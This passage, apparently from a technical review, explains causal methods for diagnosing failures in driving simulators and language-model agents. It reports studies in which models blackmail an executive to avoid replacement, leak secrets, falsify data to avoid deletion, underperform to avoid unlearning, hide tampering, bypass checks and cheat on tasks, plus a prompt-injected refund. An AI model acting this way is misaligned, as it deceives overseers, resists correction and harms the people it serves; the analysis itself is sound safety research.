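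Step 6 can take the most runs, because a group of k obstacles has 2^k subsets. Elimelech and colleagues' earlier algorithm, which used the same kind of ranking to look for sufficient sets, had this problem. They tested it on 32 crashes with 6 to 15 obstacles. With 15 obstacles and 100 sampled removals, the ranking was poor and left large groups to prune, so the median search took 1,261 runs, more than the 1,152 of an exhaustive search. With 200 samples, it took 399. Without pruning, the search took only 109 runs with 100 samples, but the median answer contained 9.5 obstacles when three were enough.

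### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Removal is a crude intervention when a small shift in position might have been enough. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov and colleagues replace the number of obstacles in the degree of responsibility with a distance:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + d)

where d is the size of the smallest change, among those that involve the obstacle, that avoids the crash. An obstacle scores close to 1 if a slight nudge would have been enough.

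In one scene, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 form the only sufficient set. Removing any one of them avoids the crash, but so does removing obstacle 0 or obstacle 5, so all five have a responsibility of 1 under the old measure. Under the new measure, which uses distances, obstacle 8 scores 0.90, 9 scores 0.66 and 7 scores 0.55, while 5 and 0 score below 0.4. The new ranking reduced the number of runs needed to find a sufficient set, often by a large margin.

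The same scene shows that a real controller can violate monotonicity, since obstacles 0 and 5 pass the but-for test but belong to no sufficient set. Removing only obstacle 0, while keeping the sufficient set of 7, 8 and 9, produces a run without that crash. Yaacov and colleagues suggest generating more examples of the same crash by keeping a sufficient set in place and varying everything else, but each new scene generated this way needs its own test.

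### Comparison with other ways of finding a fix

Yaacov and colleagues also used necessary sets to generate counterfactuals, scenes similar to the original in which the failure does not happen. Their method uses a third of its runs to find necessary sets, then randomly changes only the obstacles in those sets. They compared it with a random search that can change any obstacle and with DeCaF, a tool from *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026). DeCaF learns from earlier runs which inputs lead to failure, and the version they tested looks for the nearest inputs that passed.

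These are the results for a straight MetaDrive track with 18 obstacles, where DeCaF did particularly badly:

| Measure | Necessary sets | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures avoided, 100 runs | 75% | 15% | 45% |
| Failures avoided, 200 runs | 80% | 35% | 50% |
| Average distance from the original scene, 400 runs | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Time, 400 runs | 7 minutes | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |

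In LiteRacer, random search and the necessary sets both found a way to avoid every crash, so the necessary sets' only advantage there was that their changes were smaller. Across both simulators, the necessary sets gave smaller changes than DeCaF in 74 of 75 settings. These averages cover only the scenes where all three methods succeeded, which makes the distances comparable but leaves out the harder cases.

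DeCaF may also have been at a disadvantage because Ghazal and colleagues designed it for signals that change over time, such as a driver's use of the throttle and brake. In their own tests on three simulated vehicle systems, the same version fixed 82% of failures on average. The comparison is good evidence that identifying the relevant obstacles before changing anything helps, but weaker evidence about how well DeCaF works in general.

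### From obstacles to language-model agents

The algorithm needs only a way to remove factors, rerun the system and recognise the failure, so it could also work on a language-model agent. The rule about observed obstacles would apply to web pages, because a page the agent never opened cannot have prompted it to leak the file. The agent might still open that page once the analyst removes another one. The rule would not apply to settings such as mail approval, which affect what the agent can do whether or not it reads about them.

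Randomness is a bigger obstacle. In the simulators, the same scene always produces the same run, so one run settles each test. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, found 515 model-task pairs in which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

Suppose an agent leaks the file in 30% of runs. If the analyst makes a removal that has no effect, there is still about a 4% chance that nine runs will all be free of leaks. Among 100 such removals, tested with nine runs each, about four should look like fixes. An analyst who stops at the first apparent fix is likely to pick one of these, and so needs to test the final answer again on many fresh runs. Testing real agents can also be slow. The simulators completed 400 runs in under half an hour, but testing 100 removals with nine ten-minute agent runs each would take 150 hours, unless the analyst ran them in parallel.

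Researchers have adapted delta debugging to language models. *TRIM* (2026) compares it with a method for shrinking the code changes that coding agents produce. One version of that method repeats its passes until the result is 1-minimal. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies delta debugging to models that refuse harmless requests. When a model refused to answer "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", the search singled out the word "kill", and replacing it with "terminate" got the model to answer.

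Zhou and colleagues had to adapt the method. Deleting arbitrary pieces of text can leave nonsense, so they removed whole sentences first and split a sentence into words only when it was the last one left. A refusal can be partial or hedged, so they used a second model to judge each response. They also turned off random sampling to make the tests more repeatable. When they rewrote only the fragments that the search found, refusals fell by an average of 69% on two benchmarks.

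They warn that a fragment is a minimal sufficient trigger, not the unique root cause, because a prompt may contain several triggers and its parts may interact. The search returns only one trigger per prompt, so rewriting that trigger may leave another in place, as with Mozilla's menu tags.

The car's simulator also supplies a list of obstacles, whereas an agent's instructions, memory, tools and permissions do not come divided into factors. Someone has to divide them, and that choice limits what the search can find. For example, a search over the words of a prompt could find the ambiguous instruction but not the fact that the mail tool needed no approval.

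## Changing prompts and settings to explain a language model's misbehaviour

Researchers who write their own test scenarios can choose the factors in advance and switch them on and off. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, did this with 16 language models from several developers. Each model played an agent that handled email for a fictional firm and could send messages without human approval. In a scenario that tested for blackmail, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair. In another that tested for espionage, a competitor asked for confidential defence blueprints.

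### Two triggers

The researchers varied two factors:

- T: the firm threatens the model, usually by planning to replace it later that day.
- G: the model's goal, such as serving American interests, conflicts with the firm's new direction.

They ran versions with both factors, with one of them, and with neither. With neither, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked anything (Llama 4 Maverick, in one run out of 100). Misconduct appeared in the other three versions. Each factor was therefore enough without the other, and neither was necessary:

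F = B and (T or G)

Here B stands for everything the failing versions had in common. T and G have the same role as the ambiguous instruction and the hostile web page in the leaked file.

B included at least three conditions that the experiment did not vary. The model had leverage (the affair) or something to leak (the blueprints). It was free to send email. It had no acceptable alternative, because the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that the executive's likely successors agreed with him.

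The first two are necessary almost by definition, since nobody can threaten to reveal a secret they don't know or send a threat without a way to send it. They were not enough on their own, because the versions with neither T nor G had them too. An experiment is needed to tell whether the lack of an alternative was necessary. Anthropic reports that models preferred ethical options when they had them, but the two-by-two design does not show how far blackmail would have fallen if the model could have reached the board, for example.

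B also included wording in the prompt. In every version, Anthropic told the models to deliberate about their next steps. Hopman and colleagues (2026) later tested a similar instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

The claim that neither T nor G is necessary also depends on how broadly one describes the failure. Anthropic's main test of T alone measured blackmail, while its main test of G alone measured espionage. These tests show that some kind of misconduct can happen without a threat, but they don't show that blackmail can happen without one.

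Removing G also changed several things at once. The researchers removed both the conflict and the model's assigned goal, and where there was a threat, they described the replacement model as sharing the current model's goals instead of opposing them. Any of these edits could explain a difference in behaviour.

### How often a factor was needed

Language models misbehave in some runs and not in others, so the but-for test may give different answers for different runs. For such cases, the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed the probability of necessity (PN), which is the probability that the failure would not have happened without the factor, given that both the factor and the failure occurred.

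Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what failure rates reveal about it. Let p be the failure rate with the factor and q the rate without it, and suppose that the experimenter decides which runs get the factor. Then

max(0, (p − q)/p) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − q)/p)

The reasoning is the same as for Ann's aspirin. Let x be the share of runs that would fail with the factor but not without it. Then x is at least p − q and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q. Dividing these limits by p gives the bounds.

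Applied to Anthropic's blackmail rates, the formula shows how often the models needed the goal conflict when they also faced replacement:

| Model | Blackmail with T and G | Blackmail with T only | PN of the goal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0.18 to 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 0.68 to 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 1 |

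The conflict was nearly redundant for Claude Opus 4, but it was necessary, or close to it, for GPT-4.1, which produced no blackmail in 100 runs with the threat alone. That result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would lower the bound to 0.96. The claim that neither factor is necessary is true of the 16 models as a group, but an investigator looking into blackmail by GPT-4.1 would be wrong to rely on it.

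The bounds become a single number if the factor is monotone, meaning that it never prevents a failure that would have happened without it. The share x can exceed p − q only if some runs fail without the factor but not with it. Monotonicity rules these runs out, so PN is exactly (p − q)/p. Epidemiologists often use this figure without stating the assumption. Without monotonicity it is only a lower bound, but that can be enough to show that the factor was probably necessary. Courts have often held a defendant responsible when an exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease. PN is then above one half, provided that nothing else explains the difference in risk.

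That proviso matters for anyone working from logs. Suppose an agent leaks files in 10% of the runs with ambiguous instructions and in 2% of the others. The formula then gives a lower bound of 0.8. But the ambiguous runs may also involve more hostile web pages. If the analyst repeats those ambiguous runs with clear instructions and 7% still leak, the lower bound is only 0.3. Tian and Pearl give a general form of this correction, which combines logs with experiments. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how knowing the way the factors influence one another can tighten the bounds further.

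### When one reason hides another

Aditya and Gerson, working in the MATS research programme, asked Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a firm based in Myanmar. The firm's files included a legal review revealing that its main client used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model told the investors about this without being asked, an action that some people would call misconduct and others would praise.

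When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, disclosure fell to 0%. The material as a whole was therefore necessary. To find out which aspects of the situation mattered, they changed them separately and then together:

| Change | Disclosure rate | PN of what was changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | |
| Remove the ethical content (the system tracks vehicles, not people) | 35% | 0.46 to 1 |
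| Remove the sentence saying that the workflow is automated | 51% | 0.22 to 0.75 |
| State that investors face no financial risk | 54% | 0.17 to 0.71 |
| State that the operations are lawful | 56% | 0.14 to 0.68 |
| Move the firm from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% | 0.09 to 0.63 |
| Remove several major factors together | about 3% | 0.95 to 1 |

At least 46% of the disclosures would not have happened without the ethical content. If that content never discourages disclosure, the figure is exactly 46%. PN would be 1 if, without the ethical content, every run that disclosed would have stayed silent and every silent run would have disclosed. Removing evidence of abuse seems unlikely to make silent runs disclose, so the true figure is probably near the lower bound.

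No single aspect was necessary for most disclosures, but removing several together prevented at least 95% of them. These aspects are close to a necessary set, as defined earlier, though nobody showed that all of them had to be removed to get this result.

The country seemed almost irrelevant, and the six-point drop was not statistically significant. It turned out to matter in a version where the researchers had already removed several stronger reasons. There they varied both the country and a cue that the firm had misrepresented its business:

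| | Cue present | Cue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Removing the cue alone had no effect, and changing the country alone had little effect, but changing both nearly ended the disclosures. This is another case of overdetermination, and an investigator who tested the factors one at a time could have dismissed both.

Strong reasons can also hide weak ones in a simpler way. Suppose that each reason has its own independent chance of prompting disclosure, and that one is enough. If the country has chance c, and the other reasons together produce disclosure in a share r of runs, then changing the country lowers the rate by

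c × (1 − r)

because the country makes a difference only in runs where nothing else has prompted disclosure. With c at 16%, the formula predicts a drop of about 7 points when r is 59%, and about 16 points when r is 3%. The observed drops were 6 and 16. The country may therefore have been equally influential in the original scenario and in the most stripped-down one, with less room to show it in the original. The formula does not fit the version with the cue still in place, where it predicts a drop of 14 points and the researchers saw 5. Unless that gap is noise, the cue and the country tended to prompt disclosure in the same runs.

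The table of changes also omits the email's recipient, which the researchers tested separately. With the surveillance material unchanged, the model disclosed it in 88% of emails to the board, 65% to new investors, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Ethical concern about surveillance alone should not produce such a large difference between investors and a regulator. Aditya and Gerson still regard that concern as the main driver, but they describe the disclosures as protecting recipients with a stake in the firm, rather than as a general commitment to telling the truth.

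### Scenarios tuned until they fail

When misconduct is rare, researchers may revise their prompts to make it more frequent, as Anthropic did with two Claude models. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, warn that removing a factor after such tuning can mislead researchers, a problem they call circular analysis. Suppose researchers write a scenario with a threat, see no misconduct, and keep rewording it until some appears. They then delete the threat, and the misconduct falls. Because they chose that exact wording for its high rate of misconduct, which may have been partly luck, many other edits might have lowered the rate too.

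This tuning probably does not account for Anthropic's main result, because Gemini 2.5 Pro played no part in it, yet its blackmail rate was 78% with the threat alone and zero with neither factor. The exact rates are less reliable. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up study by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), includes a similar warning. By then, Anthropic had reported substantial progress against the original blackmail behaviour (a later section explains how), so the researchers searched for new failures. In 11 of 20 runs of one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an AI experiment to which it objected, while ten of the other eleven models never did so covertly. The researchers had developed that scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they caution that a low rate for another model may only mean that they had not found the version in which it would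 misbehave.

Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by testing each rewording on randomly chosen models and random combinations of factors. They varied 12 factors independently in 11 scenarios and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. The misconduct was milder than blackmail. In one scenario, an assistant that sorted a chief executive's messages could suppress a message that recommended discontinuing the assistant.

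They estimated the effect of each factor with a logistic regression:

log odds of misconduct = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

The odds are the probability of misconduct divided by the probability of no misconduct. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts about the same as one from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds. A rise from 50% to 51% counts for much less than one from 1% to 2%, even though both are rises of one percentage point.

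Six of the factors were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent that plans ahead to protect its goals. These included threats, oversight and whether the misconduct would achieve anything. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text and general instructions about how to behave. Each group accounted for about half of the variation that the regression could explain.

The study separated two changes that Anthropic had made together: giving the model a goal, and putting that goal in conflict with the humans around it. Both had large effects, and 92% of the clear effects were increases in misconduct. Whether the misconduct would work had little effect. This is some evidence that the models were not weighing consequences closely, although Järviniemi and colleagues note that their clues about whether it would work may have been too subtle.

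The regression is better suited to identifying what tends to cause misconduct than to explaining a particular failure. It gives each factor a single effect on the log odds, regardless of the other factors, so it cannot represent the pattern in Kimi K2.5's disclosures, where the country mattered much more without the misrepresentation cue.

### One trigger with many parts

Hopman and colleagues found a failure with nearly the opposite structure. They looked for scheming in four realistic settings and found almost none, except by Gemini 3 Pro in one of them. There, the model had to summarise a budget spreadsheet for a user, and the cheapest option in it was to delete the model. In 3 of 100 runs, it falsified the data. When the researchers added a passage from the prompt of Comet, an AI web browser, the rate rose to 59%. They then changed other parts of that version:

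| Change | Scheming rate | Lower bound on PN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | |
| Remove the Comet passage | 3% | 0.95 |
| Remove the threat of deletion | 3% | 0.95 |
| Make the model's analysis one input among many | 7% | 0.88 |
| Remove the file-editing tool | 7% | 0.88 |
| Remove all tools | 63% | 0 |

Each of the first four changes prevented most of the scheming, so the failure had close to a single sufficient set of conditions, with at least four members. Any one of several reasons could be enough for Kimi K2.5 to disclose, whereas Gemini 3 Pro needed several conditions at once to scheme. Gemini's failure is therefore easier to prevent, because an engineer only has to remove one condition. But a low rate of scheming in testing is also less reassuring, because a small change to the prompt or the tools could supply a missing condition.

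The last two rows show that this failure is not monotone. The model schemed in 7% of runs without the editing tool, but in 63% without any tools. The remaining tools therefore prevented scheming in many runs, and removing them as an extra precaution would have undone the fix. Since tools can prevent scheming as well as enable it, the lower bounds on PN for the tools may not be its exact values.

The experiments also give a reason to check whether an edit changes only the factor it was meant to change. With some combinations of the other factors, the model schemed more often when told that the user would read the spreadsheet later, although the greater chance of being caught should have deterred it. The model's reasoning suggested that the added sentence increased oversight but also drew attention to the chance to edit the spreadsheet before the review.

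Järviniemi and colleagues found little sign that models' misconduct depended on whether it would work, whereas Gemini 3 Pro rarely schemed when its analysis did not decide the outcome. The results are compatible, because the first averages over many models and scenarios and the second comes from a single model with a prompt chosen for its high rate of scheming.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini models in more ordinary conditions. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave the models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code, where a scheming model could have pursued its own ends. Unlike Anthropic's scenarios, these tasks did not force the model to choose between failure and harm. The models schemed only when the researchers added prompts that encouraged agency (awareness of their situation or pursuit of goals), gave them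 a hidden goal, or did both, and even then only sometimes.

This fits Hopman and colleagues' finding that the wording of the prompt was almost necessary for scheming. But models rarely suspected a test, and when they did, the usual reason was a prompt that encouraged agency. Some of the scheming may therefore have come from this suspicion rather than from increased agency.

### From factors to motives

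An investigator may know which factors a failure depended on and still not know why the model acted as it did. In one of Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but much more often failed to send it when there was one. The models may have been pursuing a goal of their own, but they often asked the user for clarification first, which could simply be sensible when colleagues disagree.

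Model forensics is the attempt to settle such questions. *Model Incrimination*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets out a procedure. The investigator first looks for possible motives in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. This text can be misleading, so the investigator uses it only to suggest hypotheses. The investigator then changes the environment in ways that should have different effects depending on which hypothesis is true. Nobody can look up the real motive, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

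Aditya and Gerson's study of deliberate underperformance shows why changing prompts and settings matters. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, took an arithmetic test after reading that its developers would make it unlearn what it knew if it scored above 50%. It deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. Its chain of thought often showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to do badly, even though the behaviour looks like self-preservation.

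An edit that clears up the confusion but leaves the threat in place can distinguish the two hypotheses, because a model that was protecting itself should still fail the test. Aditya and Gerson tried two sets of edits. One marked the passage about consequences as a comment for developers and removed a sentence about deciding whether to deploy the model. The other moved the passage into a log of deleted text, so the model could tell that the consequences still applied but that the user had not meant it to see them. With these edits, underperformance fell to 4.2% for R1, and from 31.6% to zero for OpenAI's o3. The probability of necessity for the confusion was therefore at least 0.93 in R1, and the threat without the confusion produced very little underperformance.

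In another of their cases, a file contained a note in which an earlier copy of the model said it had tampered with a test so that nobody could use the model for autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs. The rate fell to 7.4% when the researchers attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing developer but kept the reason the same, so opposition to weapons cannot explain the difference.

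One possible explanation is that R1 trusted a copy of itself more than it trusted a developer. Another is that it wanted to act consistently with its earlier self. R1 expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), which counts against greater trust. Resampling sentences of its reasoning, a method covered in the next section, also pointed to consistency. But the effect depended on the note's wording, as R1 hid the tampering much less often without the line "I hope you understand why I did this."

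*Model Incrimination* reports a case where the procedure resolved one question but not another. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic type check to a software library and commit the change. The library's many existing type errors blocked the commit. The model was supposed to fix them, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check, and it often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

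The model took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. The researchers also asked it about the same situation in the third person. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have said that the errors did not need fixing, but it never did. The paper concludes that the model has a real tendency to prefer less work.

It was unclear whether the model believed it was going against the user's wishes. If so, it might try to hide what it had done. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, including a narrow option that would have left out the shortcut. They expected a model that was hiding something to choose the narrow option more often after taking a shortcut than after fixing the errors, but they never saw this difference.

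That result is weak evidence of innocence. The model might have known that it was disobeying but been unwilling to cover it up. It might also have suspected a test, or failed to see that the narrow review would protect it. A failed prediction may only mean that the test did not work, even though a successful one would have supported the hypothesis because few other hypotheses imply the same result.

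### The reasons that models give

Asking the model why it misbehaved would take much less work than changing prompts and settings. In one test of how a model's own account relates to its behaviour, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in an evaluation.

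These figures do not show that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail, because the researchers did not control what the model concluded. A model already inclined towards blackmail might also be more inclined to call the situation real. The researchers did control whether the prompt raised the question, and raising it greatly reduced blackmail, whatever the model believed. With the question, the overall blackmail rate was between 16% and 30%, depending on what happened in the 13.8% of runs where the model reached no conclusion. Without it, the rate was 86% when the model faced only a threat and 96% when it also had a goal conflict.

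Kimi K2.5's explanations for its disclosures were only partly accurate. When Aditya and Gerson required it to justify each edit to the email, it mentioned protecting investors in 100% of the disclosing runs, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. The order was different in the experiments, where ethics had by far the largest effect. When asked to rank its motives, the model most often put human rights first, which matches the experiments. Asking for a ranking may have worked better because the model could not endorse every respectable reason equally.

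Kimi K2 Thinking's answers also depended on how the question was worded. The model cheated on a number-guessing task by reading the answer from a file. When asked afterwards whether this was legitimate, it answered yes about 80% of the time, but it never did so when asked about the same action in the third person.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested such explanations more systematically. They gave eight models and model settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families two tasks: choosing a financial adviser for a client described by 18 features, and rating the risk of a prompt containing three or four risky elements. Each model also had to pick from a fixed list the three factors that had influenced it most, and rank them.

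The researchers then measured each factor in two ways:

- Necessity score: change only that factor, run the model three times, and record how often its decision changes.
- Sufficiency score: keep that factor, remove the other changeable ones, run the model three times, and record how often its decision stays the same.

The necessity score is a repeated but-for test. If the model always gave the same answer to the unchanged input, p would be 1 and the score would equal Pearl's probability of necessity. If the answer sometimes varied even with the input unchanged, the score would be too high, because it would count some changes that the factor didn't cause.

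The order in which models listed their reasons agreed only modestly with the measurements. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation with the necessity score was 0.35 for choosing advisers and 0.43 for rating prompts. For sufficiency, it was 0.35 and 0.58. The models also left out factors that seemed more important than ones they named:

| At least one unnamed factor scored higher than a named one | Choosing advisers | Rating prompts |
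|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The figures for advisers make the models look worse than they are. Each figure compares the highest score among about 15 unnamed factors with the lowest among three named ones, and with only three runs per factor, some unnamed factor will often score high by luck. The prompts also had at most four risky elements, which left little to omit. The three named client features had an average necessity score of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three highest-scoring unnamed features. Pawar and colleagues chose those unnamed features after seeing the scores, so the models did better than chance. But a supervisor who checked only the three named features would often miss another that mattered as much.

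When rating prompts, models named jailbreak attempts (efforts to talk a model out of its safety rules) more often than any other risk. Harmful requests and requests for illegal advice both influenced the ratings more than jailbreak attempts did. The models may have named the risk that sounded most serious.

When choosing advisers, GPT-5.4 was less likely to leave out a factor with a higher sufficiency score if it reasoned more. It left one out in 76% of responses with reasoning switched off and in 40% at its highest reasoning setting. The order in which it listed its reasons did not improve as steadily.

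An explanation can be accurate even if its necessity score is low. Suppose a model recommends an adviser, and the client's age and goals both support that choice. Changing either one alone leaves the recommendation the same, so both have a necessity score of zero, although each might be enough to produce the recommendation without the other. A model that named both would explain its recommendation accurately but do badly on the necessity test. Both factors would score well on sufficiency, and changing them together would show that the recommendation depended on having at least one of them.

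## Finding the decisive step in an agent's run

The experiments in the previous section changed the conditions a model worked under, but an agent's own actions can also be factors. When a run of sixty steps fails, an engineer may want to know which step caused the failure, to correct that step or restart the agent before it.

Zhang and colleagues set out this task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced the Who&When benchmark. They define the decisive step as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is the but-for test applied to steps, and the definition specifies the earliest because several steps often pass the test. *Causal Agent Replay* gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with an embedded instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it,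 issues the refund and writes to the customer. Correcting the decision or blocking the refund would have saved the money, but the refund only carried out the earlier decision.

Each step depends on the steps before it, so an analyst who changes one step has to let the agent choose the later steps again. The analyst also has to replace the step rather than remove it, because an agent that doesn't take one action will take another. Methods can disagree about which step was decisive because they use different replacements.

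### Reading the transcript

The method that needs the least computation gives the finished transcript to a language model, called a judge, and asks which step was decisive, without rerunning anything. On the Who&When benchmark in 2025, the best methods named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Newer models do better. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5 found the step in 41.8% of runs in one part of the benchmark by repeatedly halving the section of transcript it searched, and in 49.2% with a method called ErrorProbe.

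The decisive step is harder to find in longer runs. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that accuracy on Who&When averaged about 15% for runs of ten steps and fell to almost zero for runs of nearly 100. In its method, a language model works out which steps depended on which, then judges how the outcome would have changed if a given step had been right. This improved accuracy by up to 8.27%. But the model only predicts what the agent would have done after the correction, so the result depends on how accurate that prediction is.

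The Who&When labels also came from people reading transcripts, so a high score on that benchmark means agreement with a reader. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) makes its labels by experiment. It replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects an error there and lets the agent continue. It keeps the run only if it now fails, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each with a known error at a known step. The injected error is very likely a but-for cause of the failure, since the run succeeded without it, although an agent that continues with new random choices can also fail by bad luck.

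Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested three models on 311 of these runs, all from an agent that plays a text game. GPT-4.1 identified the right step in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. A simple classifier that rated each step by its words alone, without seeing the task or any other step, scored 100%. In one run, it picked out the agent's false claim that a book was ready to be placed, without reading the earlier step that recorded that the book was not there. A classifier of the same kind found the error in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from a second agent, so the injected errors apparently leave traces in the wording.

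In 310 of the 311 text-game runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the injected error, which also revealed where the error was. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, fell by at most 9.

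Natural failures, which agents produce on their own, seem to lack such traces. Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a benchmark with both injected and natural failures. A classifier that saw one turn at a time found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A judge's score on injected errors is therefore a poor guide to how well it would diagnose a real incident, especially if it was trained on such errors.

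A judge can also score well by using an error's position. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks.

### Running the agent again

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared judges' labels with what happens when an agent continues from different points in a failed run. They restored the state of a coding agent's run after a given step and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of these continuations that succeed is an estimate of

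V(t) = P(success | everything up to step t, and the steps still allowed)

In a failed run, V starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero. Suppose V starts at 0.60, is 0.55 after step 10 and falls to 0.10 after step 11. Step 11 then accounts for 0.45 of the 0.60 lost, or 75%. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the decisive step.

They asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs. The 188 answers fell as follows:

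| Position of the judge's answer | Answers |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 |
| At the largest drop | 7 |
| After it, while the agent might still have recovered | 45 |
| After the agent had almost no chance left | 43 |
| No mistake found | 26 |

The chance of success did not fall at 66% of the 162 steps the judges marked. A human with a software background did only slightly better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested. Two of the judges also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Some of those may have been real mistakes, but they did not cause a failure.

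The difference matters when the labels are used to decide when to abandon a run and restart. In a calculation from the recorded runs, restarting when V had fallen far enough raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, and real restarts confirmed the advantage. Restarting at a judge's label lowered success by 0.03 to 0.08.

The 47 runs came from only 21 tasks, and measuring V took an average of 331 continuations per run. The exact position of the largest drop is uncertain in most runs, because only 13 of the 47 had the larger samples on both sides of it. The finding that V often did not fall at the marked steps is more reliable, because the researchers tested those steps directly.

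V also compares a step with what the same agent usually does from that point. If an agent misreads a certain file on every attempt, its chance of success doesn't drop when it misreads the file again. A judge could still reasonably mark the misreading as the first mistake, because a better agent would have read the file correctly. Some of the disagreement between judges and measurements may therefore come from comparing the step with different baselines.

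*Causal Agent Replay* also compares the agent with itself. It holds the steps before step k as they were, has the agent choose step k again, and runs forward many times to see how often the outcome is still bad. The later steps are random too, which can make an irrelevant early step look important. Suppose that only the second of three steps matters, and that the agent gets it wrong 60% of the time:

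| Step chosen again | Steps held as they were | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 100% |

Choosing step 1 again helps only because the agent then also chooses step 2 again. The method therefore selects the latest step with a clear effect, which here is step 2. Its author, Jaineet Shah, calls this the point of commitment. In the refund case, choosing the payment step again would probably change nothing, because the agent had already decided to issue the refund, so the method selects that decision.

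The rule identifies only one step, even when a failure needed two. For such cases, *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values, the game-theory method mentioned earlier for dividing liability. In one test, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses it afresh. Both went wrong in the recorded run. Choosing the second step again prevents the failure 70% of the time. Choosing the first again means the second is also chosen again, so it prevents the failure 1 − 0.3², or 91%, of the time. The two figures add up to 161%, although choosing both steps again prevents the failure only 91% of the time.

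The Shapley value averages a step's contribution over two situations, one where the agent chooses the other step again and one where it stays as it was:

½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455

The other step gets the same value, and the two add up to 0.91. The program's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45.

These shares are fair, but they don't show which fix would work. In the original test, both errors were necessary factors, so correcting either step would have prevented the failure. If either error is enough to cause the failure on its own, the two steps again get equal shares, 0.245 each, but the failure is overdetermined and an engineer has to correct both. Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with known answers, so it is unclear how well it works on real agents.

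### When a replacement rescues the run

Another approach is to replace a step with a better one. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the step and information about the failure, and the model generates three corrected versions with small edits. The step gets a responsibility score of 1 if any version leads to success, and 0 otherwise. If several versions work, the method keeps the one closest to the original.

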